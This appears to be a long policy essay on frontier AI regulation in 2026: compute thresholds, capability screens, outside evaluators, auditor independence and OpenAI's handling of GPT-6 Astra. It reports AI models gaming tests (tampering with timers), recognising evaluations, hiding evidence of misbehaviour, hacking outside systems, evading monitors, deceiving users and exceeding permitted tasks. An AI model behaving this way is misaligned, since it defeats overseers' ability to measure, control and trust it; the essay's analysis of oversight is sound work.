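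The comparison has some weaknesses. OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text, and it changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the scores. Kaplan was also arguing against a competitor's proposal. But his case doesn't depend on small differences, and it fits the independent estimate for GPT-5.

Legal thresholds in the EU and California also differ from a limit on loss because they count the compute used for reinforcement learning. Counting it should separate o3 from GPT-4o better than loss does, but it probably would not place o3 above GPT-4.5, since even GPT-5, a later and stronger model, probably used less total compute than GPT-4.5.

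### The Claude models below 10^26

Kaplan also wrote that Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, and considerably less for many of them, which challenges the American threshold more directly. Sam McCandlish, another of the company's co-founders, wrote on X that this was true even of some models that had "pushed the frontier of capabilities". *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong forum discussion, links to another post in which McCandlish said that the figure includes training after pre-training.

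McCandlish did not name the models or explain how Anthropic counted their compute, except that the count included later training. For example, he did not say whether it included compute for synthetic data, or whether any of the smaller models was trained using a larger one. The counting method could matter for a model close to the threshold. Nobody outside the company has checked the figure.

Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, makes an informed guess that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 fall below 10^26 FLOP, possibly along with Opus 5, while the Mythos and Fable models and probably Opus 5.5 exceed it. He had previously guessed that Anthropic used 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train the early Opus 4 models, but lowered his estimates after the announcement. Epoch AI's speculative 2025 estimate for the original Claude Opus 4 was also above 10^26. Both of these earlier estimates may have been too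 high, which would mean that outsiders overestimated how many models the threshold covered.

If the statement is accurate, most of Anthropic's 2026 releases were not "frontier models" under California's SB 53. Anthropic is probably still a large frontier developer, because it needs to have trained only one model above 10^26 operations, so it must publish a framework and follow it. But the duty to publish a transparency report with the results of risk assessments applies only to new frontier models, so Anthropic apparently did not have to publish one for most of the year's Claude models. It published system cards anyway, which was good practice, but the law was meant to end the reliance on voluntary disclosure.

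A company that kept all its models just below 10^26 operations would escape SB 53 entirely, including its framework requirement, no matter how capable the models were or how much the company earned.

The EU's threshold has held up better. At 10^25, it is a tenth of the American threshold, and Anthropic has not said that any of its leading models fell below it. Even if one did, the AI Act's definition would still cover it if it matched the most advanced models. Hooker's criticism therefore looks right about 10^26 but premature about 10^25, although the same trend is reducing the compute required for any given capability.

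Nesov replies to the pessimists in the discussion that the threshold only has to be low enough to cover models with the abilities that matter. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and that 2026 methods are about three times as efficient, so matching it would still take about 10^26 FLOP. If so, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would leave a tenfold margin for models of that strength. If efficiency tripled every year, the margin would last about two years. The margin offers no protection if a model weaker than Fable 5.0 is already dangerous.

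### Incidents that the law doesn't reach

The threshold also affects which incidents developers must report. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarises SB 53's reporting duty, which covers only incidents that involve frontier models. If one of the Claude models that broke into outside organisations in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, Anthropic had no duty under SB 53 to report what that model did, even if someone had been hurt.

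Most public criticism has been about a different limit, the requirement that most reportable incidents involve harm to people. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls this a high bar. The requirement may have excluded from reporting the attack on Hugging Face, in which two OpenAI models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

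Governor Newsom ordered a review after these incidents, and California's Government Operations Agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the report recommends requiring companies to report any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt. This would remove the injury requirement, but models below 10^26 FLOP would still not be covered unless the legislature also extended the reporting duty to them.

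Accounts of the report differ on how many companies the new rules would cover. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", whereas Wiblin describes minimum standards for every large frontier company. If Wiblin is right, the definition of "frontier" would matter more than it does now, because much stricter duties would depend on it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, also treats the choice of companies as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages these risks for years.

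An early version of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer as technology advanced, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A later Assembly analysis reports that legislators responded to the bill's opponents by removing that power, excluding foundation models below the compute threshold, and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. With the power to update the definition, the Attorney General might have been able to respond to Anthropic's disclosure without waiting for new legislation.

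### Three models to sort

The compute threshold is easier to criticise than to replace or supplement, because a rule that covers one dangerous model may miss another. Three hypothetical models illustrate this.

An efficient frontier model takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and can take over a small company's network by itself. A large harmless model takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but its developer used old methods and left material on hacking and biology out of the training data, so it is useful mainly for translation and office work. Both models come from companies that each earn $2 billion a year from AI. A small biological model takes 10^24 FLOP and can help a skilled user make a virus more dangerous. It comes from a university spin-off with $5 million in revenue and $20 million in research spending.

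An ideal rule would require the developers of the efficient frontier model and the small biological model to run full tests, and exempt the developer of the large harmless one.

| Rule | Efficient frontier model | Large harmless model | Small biological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 FLOP | Missed | Full tests | Missed |
| More than 10^25 FLOP, and high AI revenue or research spending | Full tests | Full tests | Missed |
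| High AI revenue or research spending alone | Full tests | Full tests | Missed |
| A short screening test of capabilities | Full tests | Spared | Full tests only if the screen covers biological design |
| Designation by officials | Full tests if officials notice it and can require them | Probably spared | Full tests if the law covers specialised models |

### A lower threshold

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would treat a model as frontier above 10^25 FLOP, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The lower threshold would align the United States with the EU and cover the efficient frontier model. It would also cover many more models, since Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33 above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26.

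David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. He thinks some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

Sacks would be right if compute were the only test. At the prices Heim and Koessler use, 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, which many start-ups can afford, and the price is falling. But the bill builds on a policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework applies to a developer of very large models only if its annual revenue from AI exceeds $500 million or its annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. If the bill keeps this condition, it would not cover a start-up just because it spends $7 million on a training run. Sacks's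 warning about what will "eventually" happen is stronger, since more companies will pass $500 million in revenue as the industry grows, but a company of that size can afford to test its models.

A stronger objection to the new number is that it will also go out of date. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then in about 18 months a developer could reproduce the efficient frontier model with less than 10^25 FLOP. If it falls 5.3-fold a year, this would take about a year. By then the copy would probably no longer be among the most capable models, but it could still take over a company's network.

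Hooker's moving threshold would help only if it fell over time. If it were tied to the largest training runs, it would rise, and efficiently trained frontier models would fall further below it each year. To lower it in line with efficiency gains, a regulator would need a good estimate of how fast training methods are improving, and the published estimates differ by a factor of three.

### Revenue and research spending

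Revenue is easier to check than compute because companies already keep audited accounts. Anthropic's framework improves on California's SB 53, whose revenue test counts gross revenue from all sources. The framework's test is based on revenue from AI, with research spending as an alternative, so a well-funded laboratory with no product could meet the spending threshold before it earned anything.

The $1 billion spending limit is high, though. A company with an AI research budget of $900 million would fall below it, but could buy about thirteen training runs of 10^26 FLOP at Heim and Koessler's prices if it spent the whole budget on chips. Research budgets also have to pay for staff and experiments, but such a company could still build a very capable model.

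How a law combines its tests matters as much as the amounts it sets. SB 53 and Anthropic's framework both apply only when the model and the developer are large. Adding a developer-size test with "and" can only reduce the number of models covered, so it spares start-ups but can't cover a model that the compute threshold has missed. To fix the gap that Anthropic's disclosure revealed, a law would have to join the tests with "or", so that a developer with $2 billion in AI revenue had to assess its best model however much compute was used to train it.

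A testing duty triggered by the size of a developer's business would keep covering efficient frontier models, however efficient training became. It would also require tests of large but harmless models, because business size is an even weaker indicator of danger than compute. A law could limit this waste by requiring tests only for a developer's most capable model and any later model that clearly improves on it.

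The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists more indicators than either law or bill. They include a company valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than 500 employees working on AI, and training compute above 10^26 operations, a figure that a commission could adjust. To be covered, a company must also have systems with frontier capabilities. This is close to the mix of indicators Hooker wanted. Using several indicators makes the rule harder to avoid by manipulating one, but nearly all of these describe large companies, so they would miss the university spin-off.

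### Capability triggers

A law could instead require full tests whenever a model shows a certain level of ability. Experts advising California came close to this in 2025, when they said laws should consider risk evaluations and a model's "downstream footprint", meaning its effects once people use it, as well as its size (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*). Kaplan also prefers measures taken after training, such as capability benchmarks, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up research.

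This approach is hard to apply because nobody knows a model's abilities until someone has tested it, which is also why compute was attractive as a threshold. A short screening test could get around this. The developer would give every sizeable new model a standard set of automated questions and agent tasks, which might take a day. A model that scored above a set level would go on to the full tests, which would involve experts, outside evaluators and several weeks of work.

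An efficient frontier model would exceed that level, whatever its training compute. A large harmless model would score poorly on hacking and biology, and its developer could stop testing there. A general benchmark would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, but pre-training loss would not have, and training compute probably would not have either.

A developer that wants to avoid the full tests could make its model do badly on the screening test. Companies have a commercial reason to report high scores on general benchmarks, which should discourage cheating there. They have no commercial reason to score well on questions about viruses, so a regulator would need to keep those questions secret or have someone other than the developer run them. The screening test would also need regular updates as models approach the maximum score.

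The largest drawback of a capability screen is that a developer can't run it until the model exists and could be stolen. By then, the model may also have spent weeks in reinforcement learning with access to tools, the stage at which one of OpenAI's models reached the internet in September 2026. A compute threshold can require notification and security measures before training begins. So a capability screen is better as an addition to a compute threshold than as a replacement. A model that exceeded either one would need full tests, unless it exceeded only the compute threshold and the screen showed that it was weak.

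This combination handles both efficient frontier models and large harmless ones, but regulators would have to be sure the screen was reliable before letting a developer skip the full tests. A screening result close to the limit should not be enough to skip them.

### Designation by officials

Officials can also choose models individually. The US executive order of June 2026 takes this approach for its voluntary reviews, and a model can qualify as a "covered frontier model" because of its capabilities. In principle, officials could therefore include an efficient frontier model and leave out a large harmless one without Congress having to agree on a threshold.

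Because the reviews are voluntary, designation doesn't create a testing duty. A company that already works closely with the government may welcome a review, but the developer of the efficient frontier model might decline, for example to release it before a competitor's model. The university spin-off may never think to ask whether the order covers it.

The European Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP is stronger, because a designated model comes under the full duties of Article 55. But officials must first find the model. They are likely to hear about the efficient frontier model, because its developer will advertise its benchmark scores, but much less likely to hear about an unreleased model that only its developer's staff use. Designation could also be slow for an industry in which a company releases a new model every few weeks.

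Designation is most useful for unusual cases that a general rule can't anticipate. Small biological models are one such case, but designation can only help if the law covers them. California's definition of a foundation model excludes most specialised biological tools, and in Europe the Commission would first have to accept that a protein-design model is general-purpose, as the proposal on ESM3 argues.

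A separate threshold would be more dependable for biology. Executive Order 14110's threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequence data would have covered the spin-off's model, which used ten times that much compute. Heim and Koessler object that this threshold could cover a great many laboratories, a serious concern because most of them study harmless proteins. A lawmaker could reduce that number by covering only models whose training data include viruses that infect people, and by asking for a short screening test first. Adding a revenue or spending condition would defeat the purpose, because the developer of a dangerous biological model may be a group of twenty people.

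## Who checks the tests, and how far can their results be relied on?

The developer that builds a model usually also chooses the tests, runs them and interprets the results. Outside bodies can check this work by running their own tests, and auditors can check whether the developer followed its safety framework. These checks measure different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

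Suppose the imaginary company's framework again delays release if a model solves more than 50 of 100 hacking exercises. Its next model solves 45, so the company releases it. An outside tester then gives the same model better tools and more computing time, and it solves 60. An auditor later confirms from the company's records that the company ran the exercises, scored them correctly and applied its rule. The company passes the audit, although its model is better at hacking than the limit allows. The audit would still catch a company that recorded a score of 45 when its model had solved 60.

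| Check | Access needed | What a reassuring result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own test | The model without safeguards, its tools, and knowledge of how the company trained it | The people who know the model best looked for a dangerous ability and did not find it | Whether they looked hard enough and reported everything |
| Outside test | The model with the fewest safeguards, its full reasoning, its tools, and enough time | A team with less to gain from a good result did not find the ability either | Abilities that take more time or inside knowledge to bring out |
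| Audit against the framework | Internal records, unpublished results and staff | The company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results | Whether the promised tests were any good |

### What outsiders get to see

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had access to the finished model and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual guardrails. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which helps testers see how the model reached a result. OpenAI gave METR a guide to its Codex harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, and answered a questionnaire about risk.

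METR had good access, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. Readers can reasonably trust what METR wrote, but they can't tell whether it had to leave anything out.

Developers want to protect their trade secrets, and evaluators may need to keep their test questions private. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect neither side well enough, and protect evaluators least. Evaluators' access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information.

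An outside body can also review the developer's reasoning instead of testing the model again. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. The review shows only that Anthropic's evidence was too weak to establish that the models were safe, not that they were dangerous.

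METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published on 8 May, notes that the review and the report it examines cover only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. They therefore did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI had already tested in April. A careful review can take longer than developing a stronger model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and letting them publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days. But on 5 October, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking for the right to approve the full text of reports.

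Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted text. These terms are much better than those METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Without the architecture, METR would struggle to check Anthropic's training compute from the model's design.

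Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. It plans three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. There are good reasons to redact instructions for making a pathogen, but a right to approve the whole report goes further. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review.

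OpenAI was still finalising its contracts with outside assessors in October, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason, staff who fear for their jobs will be less open with an evaluator. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would help.

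Embedded evaluators have already found vulnerabilities that AI companies' own checks missed. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found several.

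### Government testers

A government institute doesn't need developers' fees, and its staff may know things about weapons or hostile hackers that a private evaluator doesn't. But Britain's AISI depends on developers to provide their models voluntarily, because no British law requires them to.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would formally authorise CAISI and give it $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, complained that the administration was classifying the details of how voluntary testing under President Trump's June 2026 order would work. If he is right, government tests may inform officials but give the public little basis for judging the results.

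In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim (2026) relays press reports that the White House told OpenAI in June to delay the general release of GPT-5.6, partly so that the government could finish building its testing framework. Officials were therefore controlling access to a model without a published standard for deciding whether it was safe.

### Audits in Illinois and California

The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 must have demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts, according to National Law Review. They must assess the developer's internal controls as well as its compliance. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must send it to the state and publish a summary and a redacted version, which outsiders can compare with the developer's own claims.

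California has started by regulating auditors, without requiring developers to hire one. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a voluntary scheme in which the state designates qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations". The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria and decide how it will suspend or remove auditors. Grounds for removal will include conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

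SB 813 gives developers one reason to pay for an audit voluntarily. When a court hears a claim that an AI system caused harm, it must treat an audit that met the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

AB 1405, the other law, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). People will be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate and remove the auditor from the register. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines internal controls needed to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the term the same way, an organisation that only tests how well a model can hack would not have to register.

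Under these timetables, the first Illinois audits could begin a year before California's register exists, but Newsom has since ordered the state to implement both laws faster.

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain the thinking behind California's SB 53. The law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, because they have most of the expertise, while public bodies gain the power to verify what the companies claim. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that this generates evidence for later laws without fixing rules that may soon be out of date, but that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. That gap is considerable, because the state is relying on companies years before it can verify their claims.

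### When the developer chooses the auditor

A developer that hires its own auditor can replace one that causes trouble, so the auditor may soften a finding without being asked. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them.

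His testimony is particularly telling because METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments and had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it depends on developers for access to their models and for the tokens it uses in its research. An evaluator can't do its job without access to the newest models, however well funded it is, so refusing payment doesn't remove the pressure.

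Evaluators also face pressure over what they publish. According to RBC-Ukraine, which cites Reuters, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public information. The researchers said the main findings had not changed. That is reassuring, but emphasis affects how seriously a regulator takes a finding. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for fully independent assessments, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation.

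The prospect of a job can also influence an evaluator. An early version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply as soon as their work on it ends.

Few people have the expertise to audit AI safety tests, and AI companies recruit many of them. Hashim compares the movement of outside experts into AI companies to the revolving door between regulators and industry. *Trust but Verify* lists one writer who has since joined Anthropic, an adviser who has since joined OpenAI, and another writer who now works for the California office that receives incident reports. Such moves show how hard it would be to find enough qualified auditors with no ties to the industry, though they don't show that anyone's judgement was biased.

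Under SB 813, designated auditors may charge market rates, but they can't agree to make any of the payment depend on the result. This prevents the most direct conflict of interest, a bonus for a favourable report, but the auditor may still want the company's business next year.

Governor Newsom's expert panel proposed stronger remedies in its November 2026 report. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any auditor that lacked independence or technical skill. The risk of losing a licence discourages lenient audits only if officials can recognise them, so officials may need to repeat some of the work themselves.

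The panel also asked California to consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors. This seems the most likely to work of the proposals so far, because an auditor would no longer need to please a developer to get its next assignment. The state would need officials who can match auditors to models, and enough auditors to choose from. It would also have to guarantee auditors access, since a developer could still answer slowly or withhold a version of the model to obstruct an auditor it disliked.

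In 2025, an earlier group of California experts recommended legal "safe harbors" for evaluators, similar to those for outsiders who test computer security (Inside Global Tech, 2025). These could help researchers who investigate a public model without the developer's permission, but they wouldn't give anyone access to an unreleased model.

The draft Great American AI Act would require the broadest audits. Auditors licensed by CAISI would judge whether a developer's measures were adequate to deal with catastrophic risk and, if not, say what it should do instead. The imaginary company could then fail its audit because its hacking exercises were too easy. But the bill would also block state laws on AI development for three years, and Transformer doubted in June that it would pass.

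### Abilities that a test doesn't bring out

Even an independent evaluator can get a misleading result, because weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

Developers are best placed to bring out what their models can do, but they can release a model sooner if it scores low on dangerous tasks. Outside testers have less reason to want a low score but also have less time. METR had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5, whereas a criminal group with a stolen model could work on it for months.

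Tests can also miss an ability by chance. Suppose a model can take over a network in 5% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. In a test with ten attempts, the chance that it fails every time is 0.95^10, or about 60%. An attacker who made a hundred attempts would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%, testers would need to see about 300 attempts with no successes.

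The best remedy is to test the model under conditions at least as favourable as an attacker's. Testers should use a version without safeguards, give it good tools and make many attempts. They can also raise the budget in steps. If the score stops rising well before the limit, a larger budget is less likely to reveal a new ability, but if it is still rising at the limit, testers should treat it as a minimum. Developers can leave a margin between the test result and the level that worries them.

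If a model still fails after all this, that is good evidence that an attacker with fewer resources would fail with it today. The evidence gets weaker as prompting methods and tools improve.

### When the hard tasks run out

A test suite can also become too easy to measure the newest models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR's software suite has more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR uses the suite to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. Once a model can do most of the longest tasks, its time horizon is longer than any task in the suite, so METR has to extrapolate.

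GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating made its test results harder to rely on. METR reported detecting a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. Cheating includes breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole. For example, a model asked to speed up a program might tamper with the timer.

An invented example shows why the scoring matters. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three legitimately, cheats on four and fails three. The table shows its score under three scoring rules, alongside the estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol that R&D World reported.

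| How testers count cheating | Score in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 3 out of 10, so the horizon is under 20 hours | About 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 3 out of 6, so the horizon is about 20 hours | 71 hours |
| As success | 7 out of 10, so the horizon is over 20 hours | Over 270 hours |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is right if the model cheated because it couldn't do the task, but it understates the ability of a model that could have done the task and took a shortcut. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed the data for several of the longest tasks. The confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, or from under two working days to more than five working years.

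METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. The lowest is probably the most useful, as a rough minimum, because it doesn't count any detected cheating as success. But if a framework required stronger safeguards at 100 hours, the choice of scoring rule would determine whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed them. Developers should therefore have to commit to a scoring rule before they see the results.

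Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to build, because timing a person on a month-long task means paying an expert for a month. Better security around the scoring would also help, by making cheating harder.

Evaluators can also study what models do inside the company. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* suggests examining how much AI speeds up a developer's progress, and whether its internal agents could do serious harm without being caught. These questions don't depend on a fixed set of tasks, so they don't become obsolete as models improve. But the answers can be hard to measure, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey showed.

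A low score on a hard test suite can support a claim that a model is not yet dangerous. If the model gets a near-perfect score, it can do the tasks in the suite, but the result doesn't show how much more it can do.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and such recognition seems to have become more common. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in September 2025 that the measured rate rose from 2% to 20.6% in a single experimental training run at OpenAI. The true rate could be higher, because a model may recognise a test without showing it. However, a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour.

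If a model recognised about 20% of tests at random, the results would not change much. Suppose it never misbehaves in situations it recognises as tests, but does in 5% of all others. Testers would then see it misbehave in about 4% of tests. If it recognised 95% of tests, they would see it misbehave in only 0.25% and might conclude that it was safe. Even at 20%, the error could be large if the model mostly recognised the scenarios most likely to make it misbehave, which are often the most contrived.

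A model's knowledge that it is being tested mainly affects alignment evaluations. It affects capability evaluations only if the model deliberately does badly. A model that succeeds at a task has shown it can do it, whether or not it knew about the test.

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but comparing test results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use is a better check. METR recommends analysing a developer's internal incidents and asking whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. This works only if the records are complete. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged developers to protect their logging tools as they would any other critical security system.

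A developer can also test its controls without relying on the model's honesty, by having people attack them. METR's staff did this with the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI, and they had no reason to hold back. If skilled attackers fail, that is some evidence that the controls would also stop a misaligned model, at least until models become better than the testers at evading monitors. A good score on an alignment evaluation is narrower evidence, because it shows only that the model behaved well in the situations the testers thought of. It is most convincing when the model behaves equally well in real work.

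## What happens when the tests find a dangerous model?

When a test shows that a model is dangerous, the developer has so far usually decided whether to add safeguards, limit who can use the model, or stop work on it. To decide, the developer compares the results with the capability thresholds in its own safety framework. The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that companies used capability thresholds more than any other kind of threshold.

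### OpenAI's two danger levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model at the High level makes existing routes to severe harm significantly worse. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

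| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known weapon | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Hacking | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or attacks such targets in new ways when given only a general goal |
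| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |
| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model and, for weapons and hacking, add safeguards before release | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security |

Neither level depends on training compute. OpenAI decides on safeguards without needing approval from outside the company. A group of its leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

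The duty to halt at the Critical level is weaker than it sounds, because it ends once OpenAI itself has specified what safeguards would be adequate. AI Lab Watch complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework doesn't state how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so commits the company to little. In 2026 OpenAI first had to apply these rules to a model at the Critical level.

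### GPT-6 Astra: released with limits

On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was at that level, and it explained why in *Path to Astra* (2026).

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 had scored 78.5%, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one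 attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

This is good evidence because a working attack on real software is hard to dismiss. OpenAI still had to judge whether a few successes amounted to the "many" critical systems in its definition, and it took the cautious view.

Under a strict reading, the framework might have required OpenAI to stop all work on Astra in early August. OpenAI instead let some training and testing continue under its strictest security controls and paused the rest until it met them. This fits the framework's wording, since the company was specifying new controls at the time, but it shows how much the duty depends on how the company interprets it.

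OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got it first. The released version reviews code for security and fixes flaws, but it refuses advanced tasks such as writing a program that demonstrates an attack. OpenAI kept the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders.

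The safeguards have to stop people from misusing Astra and stop Astra from attacking anything on its own. Against misuse, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still can't rely on refusals alone, because a persistent attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915^10, or nearly 60%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker would also have to get past separate filters and OpenAI's monitoring of suspicious accounts.

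To test whether Astra would attack on its own, OpenAI gave it the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in and left the surrounding systems as bait. Astra never went after the bait, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did in 56% of tests when it had no production safeguards.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI points out that it had asked for evasion in most of these cases, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. But the monitors are supposed to catch the model if its alignment fails, so OpenAI was releasing its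 most capable hacking model yet just as this second layer of protection had become less reliable.

OpenAI warned that the monitoring it uses as a safeguard may also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that have little to do with security. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but for software connected directly to the model, the task stops.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: withheld, then replaced

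Less than a month later, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, this time because of its alignment. It had planned to release the model in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

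Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* notes that GPT-6.1 wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and handled complex jobs with less help, so OpenAI gave up a better product by cancelling it. OpenAI said the decision was separate from the training pause it had announced a few days earlier. The company hoped to reuse the underlying model.

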